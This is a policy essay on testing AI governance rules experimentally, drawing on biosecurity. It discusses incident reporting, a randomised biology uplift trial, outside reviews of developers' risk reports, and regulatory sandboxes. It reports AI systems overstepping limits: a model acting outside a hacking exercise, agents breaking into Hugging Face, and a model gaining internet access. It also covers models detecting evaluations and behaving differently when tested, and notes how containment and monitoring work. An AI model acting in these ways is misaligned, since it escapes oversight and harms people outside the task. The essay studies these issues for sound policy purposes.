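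The office should also define failure in advance. It could decide that the duty has failed if developers report fewer than half of the incidents that auditors find, or if the share they report is less than 20 percentage points above the waiting group's. How the office revises the duty would depend on why it failed. If developers had never noticed the missing incidents, the office could require regular log searches. If they had noticed but thought the incidents too minor, it could rewrite the definition, as iGEM did when students kept misidentifying gene drives. Deliberate concealment would require penalties. If reports arrived on time but the same kinds of incidents kept happening, the office would need to change how it passes on warnings.

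Even this design has weaknesses. Twelve developers is a small sample, and one of them might account for most of the incidents. The office could not ethically withhold a safety warning from the waiting group, so it would have no comparison group for repeated incidents. It would have to rely on a before-and-after comparison, and the models would change during that time. Developers could also make their figures look better by keeping fewer logs, so the duty would have to specify which logs they keep.

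Incident counts also have to be compared with the total number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports both figures for a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This rate would be a poor estimate for ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release were off.

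### Testing a hazard: the Active Site trial

The most rigorous experiment among the AI cases is a randomised trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who scored the work did not know which group it came from.

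Only 4 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

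These results leave open the possibility that AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

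The trial was valuable partly because people had committed to predictions. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, so the result gave them reason to lower their estimates of the danger from models of that time. One of the organisers says in an account published by METR that several people did lower their estimates somewhat.

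But the models in the trial date from mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. According to the organiser, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release. A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, once it has published them.

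The trial tested a hazard but not the safeguards against it, since the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. A third group using the same models with the classifiers on could have shown how much protection they give. The organiser says adding another model to such a trial is fairly easy because most of the costs are fixed. For such a trial to inform a rule, a government or developer would also have to decide in advance which result would trigger a new safeguard. The organiser recommends that developers do this, and that they build the safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need.

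### Outside checks on developers' evidence

The companies that make the most capable models hold much of the evidence about those models' safeguards. Anthropic publishes risk reports based on this evidence, and METR has reviewed several sections of them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' or users' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

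That last doubt matters most for anyone who wants to treat safety as a hypothesis. A method that would rate the risk as low whether or not it was low is a weak test. The doubt also limits how long the conclusion can be relied on, because capabilities keep rising.

METR calls its review "relatively lightweight". It based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, checking the argument without running new tests on the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed the text.

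METR had far more access for a later assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, so other developers can learn from those, but they cannot check most of the reasoning or reuse the evidence. Evans and colleagues had identified the same obstacle in biosecurity.

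Outside review can still lead to corrections. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the company to update the public version. Such review is also spreading. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces that METR and three other groups will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Using a shared method across several companies would allow the comparisons that Evans and his co-authors wanted. But these assessments mostly concern models and safeguards, and a company's participation does not show whether a law or policy made it safer.

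### Revising the rules after something goes wrong

OpenAI has changed its internal rules repeatedly since July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In August it announced a two-week pause of some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* justified stronger safeguards by citing the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a published policy that specifies which safeguards dangerous capabilities require.

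In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central control can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, because it had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

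OpenAI revised an assumption after evidence went against it, which is part of the 2020 proposal. But the evidence came from an accident, a pattern FAS calls "whoops then fix". The September incident also suggests that the August measures were not enough, or were not yet fully in place. Some of the new safeguards are easy to test. OpenAI can time the halt order and count how often its own models escape containment. To test the new review rule, it would need to record how often reviewers delay or reject a model, and whether the models they approve cause fewer incidents than earlier ones did.

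OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for developers to document a structured safety argument before they continue frontier training. OpenAI aspires to full "safety cases", which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It expects its guidelines to change. A safety case could include a governance hypothesis if its authors stated which observations would prove the hypothesis wrong.

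Anthropic has also revised its framework. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for the development of novel chemical and biological weapons, along with changes to how the company reviews and redacts its reports. These thresholds determine when stronger safeguards are due, but they don't measure whether the framework is working. One possible measure is how long a broken safeguard goes unnoticed. According to a security commentator's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months. With that delay as a baseline, the next revision could be tested against a target of finding such gaps within 30 days.

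Thresholds also have to be clear enough that different people apply them the same way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If informed readers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer cannot learn much about whether the threshold is in the right place. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026) proposes "if-then" triggers for AI and biosecurity, but acknowledges that its examples do not establish validated thresholds and calls for tests in real biosecurity settings.

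### Regulatory sandboxes

FAS recommends regulatory sandboxes for biosecurity rules, and the EU has already written them into law for AI. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would add one at EU level. In a sandbox, a company can develop and test an AI system with a regulator's guidance before putting it on the market. If it follows that guidance in good faith, it does not face administrative fines under the Act for breaches during the trial. At the end the regulator writes a report on what the company did and what both sides learned.

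Such trials usually examine how a product can comply with existing law. Norway's data protection authority, for example, has published reports from its AI sandbox that explain how privacy law applies to particular projects. These reports help other companies with similar products, but they don't show whether the law protects anyone's privacy.

Sandboxes can test rules too. In a set of interviews about sandbox projects, the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs lists piloting policies and rules as one use of sandboxes (UN DESA, 2025). Spain came close to this in November 2023, when it created a sandbox by royal decree so that companies could try out the AI Act's requirements before they became binding. A trial like that can show which requirements companies misunderstand and how much compliance costs. To find out whether a requirement reduces harm, the regulator would have to do more.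 For example, it could give half the participants the draft requirement and the other half a simpler version, then have independent testers look for dangerous faults in both groups' products.

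## Which objections to governing AI by experiment hold?

Evans and his co-authors left open how to learn about failures too severe to risk. A critic can therefore object that if the failures that matter most are rare and terrible, rule-makers will see too few of them to learn anything.

### Quiet years and near misses

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year under one set of rules and 10 percent under another. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 0.90 (0.99^10) under the first set and about 0.35 (0.9^10) under the second. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only 72 percent confident that the risk was 1 percent a year.

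A tenfold difference in risk is also relatively easy to detect. A good rule might only halve a risk, say from 2 percent to 1 percent, in which case ten quiet years would raise the same person's confidence that the rule works from 50 to 53 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is below 1 percent, a government would need about 300 quiet years. That figure holds only if the risk stays constant, and AI models change every few months.

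*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth ended in disaster. Even if each launch had a 10 percent chance of failure, nine in a row would succeed 39 percent of the time.

The usual reply is to measure more frequent events, such as near misses. This works only if near misses predict catastrophes, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) studied 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017. Mines must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls and hoist failures, even when nobody gets hurt. After adjusting for hours worked, the researchers found that each additional near miss was associated with 3 percent higher odds of a fatal event at the same mine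 the next year.

Ten more near misses at a mine would mean about 34 percent higher odds of a fatal event, which is a weak signal when the odds at any one mine are so low. The link may exist only because some mines are more dangerous year after year. In that case, near-miss counts would help an inspector decide where to go, but they would not show that preventing near misses prevents deaths. Mines also reported 67 percent more near misses in the year after a fatal event, perhaps because people had become more alert.

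In other industries the relationship can be reversed. Yorio and colleagues cite research on commercial aviation in which more reported incidents went with fewer deaths. In construction, efforts to push low injury numbers to zero went with more deaths, possibly because people learned to hide problems under pressure. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, US investigators concluded that injury rates do not effectively predict a plant's risk of catastrophe. A possible reason is that minor accidents are informative about major ones only within the same category of hazard, as Bellamy found in an analysis of 23,000 serious incidents. In a doctoral thesis on patient safety, Woodier found limited evidence from any industry that learning from near misses has made people safer.

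Near misses also help only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that a working group formed after a 2013 near miss in the same place had recommended removing or relocating the helicopter route. These near misses were the same kind of event as the accident and gave the FAA the warning it needed, but no rule required it to respond.

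The objection therefore defeats any claim that an AI rule works because nothing terrible has happened yet. It is weaker against a regulator that counts near misses relevant to the danger in question and commits in advance to a response. For example, cases of agents breaking out of test environments help regulators judge the danger of losing control of agents, but a count of chatbots' factual errors does not help them judge the risk of a biological attack. If a danger produces no near misses, experiments on rules will not help, and governments will have to rely on theory and caution.

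### Waiting for evidence

A second objection is that calls for testing give industry an excuse to delay. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies to address them.

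Casper and colleagues think such a standard makes good evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them depend on money from the companies that regulation would affect. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that were not disclosed in it. This is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it does not refute the argument.

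Casper and colleagues' main argument depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI safety institute.

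Bommasani's later work is close to this position. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They recommend policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful events. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani says that policy can speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments.

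The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release. The two sides largely agree on process rules, but Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of registering models practically negligible. Paperwork has been a real burden in biosecurity, and an AI regulator should measure that burden too.

An experiment with a rule already in force differs from waiting for proof, because the rule protects people while the evidence comes in. The timing matters because of a problem van de Poel describes, which the technology scholar David Collingridge called the control dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still change it but does not know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology may be too entrenched to change, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

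The difference could disappear if the government chooses the wrong default. Suppose a legislature passes a three-year rule to prevent a rare catastrophe and will renew it only if a study shows that it reduced the risk. By the arithmetic above, the study will almost certainly be inconclusive, so the rule will lapse however good it was, and the legislature will only have delayed the demand for proof by three years. For severe risks, the legislature should keep the rule unless the evidence shows that it fails on some measurable intermediate effect or is too burdensome. This default is easy to defend for a reporting duty that imposes little burden. A ban on a type of model needs a stronger case at the outset, because keeping it by default could deprive the public of large benefits.

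### Tests that stop working

People may game the intermediate measures that a rule-maker relies on. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they will be assessed start working towards the measure and lose sight of its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them.

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco apply this to AI in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). They note that test questions have leaked into training data, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score means a better model. Developers compete on public scores, so they have reason to train for them even if they don't mean to cheat. Models can also detect that they are being evaluated, and sometimes why. A model could therefore behave well in a test and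 differently in use, even if no engineer planned it.

Gasser and his co-authors overstate how quickly models adapt to an evaluation when they write that this happens while it is under way. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and most of the adaptation happens when developers train and select the next version. But a model that detects a test can change its behaviour during it, which is enough to mislead the tester. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that evaluations could underestimate the harm a model would cause in the real world.

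The problem is milder in biosecurity. A DNA sequence does not behave differently during a screening test, although a supplier may recognise NIST as the customer and realise that the order is a test.

The objection applies directly to the 2020 proposal, which depends on observing what a rule does and then revising it, so wrong observations will lead to wrong revisions. According to Gasser and his co-authors, adaptive governance generally assumes that its instruments stay reliable enough to guide adjustment. They want an oversight body whose main job is to check the instruments. It would watch for scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top models that all score about the same, and gains on tests that don't carry over to real use. Several evaluators with different incentives would take part, and each benchmark would expire unless someone showed that it still measured what it should.

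Suppose a regulator uses a published set of dangerous requests to test developers' filters, and an independent team writes a new, secret set every year. In the first year the filters block 95 percent of the published requests and 90 percent of the secret ones. Two years later they block 99 percent of the published requests but only 80 percent of the secret ones. The published score suggests progress, while the gap between the two has grown from 5 points to 19. The filters may have got worse at blocking new requests, or the independent team may have got better at writing them. Either way, the regulator should stop relying on the published set. (These figures are invented.)

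A model that recognises tests in general can recognise a secret one too, so the regulator needs data from ordinary use. Gasser and his co-authors cite a March 2026 NIST report that found monitoring after release much less developed than testing before it. If a benchmark reaches the expiry date they propose before anyone has a replacement, the duty it was meant to check should stay in force. Otherwise, developers would benefit from making the test obsolete.

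This objection holds against any experiment that relies on one public score, and the proposed remedies reduce the problem without removing it. The problem also makes rare catastrophes harder to study, because a regulator cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out that its substitute measure has failed.

### People who did not agree to take part

Medical researchers need the informed consent of their subjects. Van de Poel explains that this does not work for a new technology, because nobody can identify everyone it might affect and asking them all would give each person a veto. The information they would need may also not exist yet. He replaces individual consent with conditions for responsible experiments, which he derives from medical ethics. The table applies some of these conditions to AI deployment, with separate answers for a model that runs on its developer's computers and one whose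 weights anyone can download.

| Condition | Model hosted by its developer | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor risks while protecting privacy | Possible, because the developer can keep logs | Mostly impossible, because others run the copies |
| Be able to adapt or stop | Yes, unless the model has escaped or someone has stolen it | No, once people have copies |
| Scale up gradually | Possible, if the developer accepts a slower launch | Only before publication |
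| Let people withdraw | Users can stop, but bystanders cannot | The same |
| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Partly, where a legislature has set rules for release | The same |
| Share risks and benefits fairly | Uncertain; victims of misuse may gain nothing from the model | The same |
| Reverse harm or compensate for it | Possible for many financial losses, but not for deaths | The same, and it may be harder to find who is responsible |

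Hosted models can meet the technical conditions, such as monitoring and stopping, much better than the political ones. For example, a person whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack did not agree to the experiment and cannot leave it. Van de Poel would not necessarily reject an experiment over one unmet condition, because he considers the conditions moral obligations that stronger reasons can override, not a checklist. But an experiment that could cause a pandemic would fail several conditions at once, and no payment could compensate the dead, so it is hard to imagine a reason strong enough to permit it.

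These objections apply mainly to deploying AI and less to testing rules for it. A government that requires incident reporting exposes the public to little new danger and adds monitoring to what van de Poel regards as an experiment already under way. The ethical problem returns when a trial relaxes protection or withholds it from some people. For example, a regulator might exempt half of all developers from a safety test to see whether the test matters. A legislature should approve such a trial openly, limit its length and exclude from it any safeguard whose failure could kill many people.

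### How biology and AI differ

The clearest difference between biosecurity and AI is speed. American policy on synthetic DNA took 24 years to get from the synthetic poliovirus of 2002 to verified screening, whereas four new frontier AI models appeared while Active Site ran a single trial. A careful study of one model may therefore be out of date by the time it is finished. Rules about conduct, such as a duty to report incidents, should stay relevant for longer because they do not depend on what one model can do.

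Regulators of biology can also watch a physical supply point, the companies that sell synthetic DNA. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing power needed for training. Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply above a threshold of cost or computing power, because governments cannot yet evaluate models well enough. Such a threshold becomes less useful over time. Bommasani and colleagues point to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which showed that developers now need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. They recommend that officials be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its value. After training, regulators barely have a supply point to watch, because copying a model's weights costs almost nothing.

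Secrecy hinders learning in both biosecurity and AI, and fear of lawsuits makes AI developers more secretive. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Experiments depend on such records, and a developer that voluntarily keeps honest ones could be worse off than one that keeps none, which is a good argument for making documentation compulsory.

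AI developers also often design their own evaluations, run them and decide what to publish. Even METR's review of Anthropic's risk report relied on the company's own account. In DNA screening, by contrast, NIST writes the test and scores the answers. Scientists who oversee their own dual-use research may lack security training, but AI developers have plenty of expertise and a large financial interest in the result, which more training would not fix. The regulator therefore needs outside testers with their own access to the models.

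In other ways AI is much easier to experiment on. A developer can run the same model thousands of times and change one safeguard, whereas a laboratory cannot repeat a year of its research under different rules. The developer can also release a new version to a small share of users and compare them with everyone else. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 risky requests and an improved version fails half as often. If a developer randomly splits two million risky requests equally between them, it should see about 100 failures with the old version and 50 with the new one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Active Site's trial had far less statistical power. Someone must still recognise each failure, but detailed usage logs make that easier.

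A regulator could use the same method to test some rules. If a law required identity checks before a model answered advanced virology questions, officials could phase the checks in by randomly chosen account and compare suspicious requests from accounts with and without them. The comparison would cover thousands of accounts instead of a dozen companies. But a determined attacker could avoid the check by opening a second account, so the trial would measure the rule's effect on casual misuse better than its effect on determined attackers, who are the rule's main targets.

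These advantages mostly end when a developer publishes a model's weights. A published model, like a pathogen that escapes a laboratory, can spread beyond recall, though the pathogen may die out on its own. A developer can therefore host the model first for some months, record attempts to misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results meet a standard set in advance. This trial would probably still underestimate the danger, because people who download the weights can remove safeguards that they could not remove from the hosted model.
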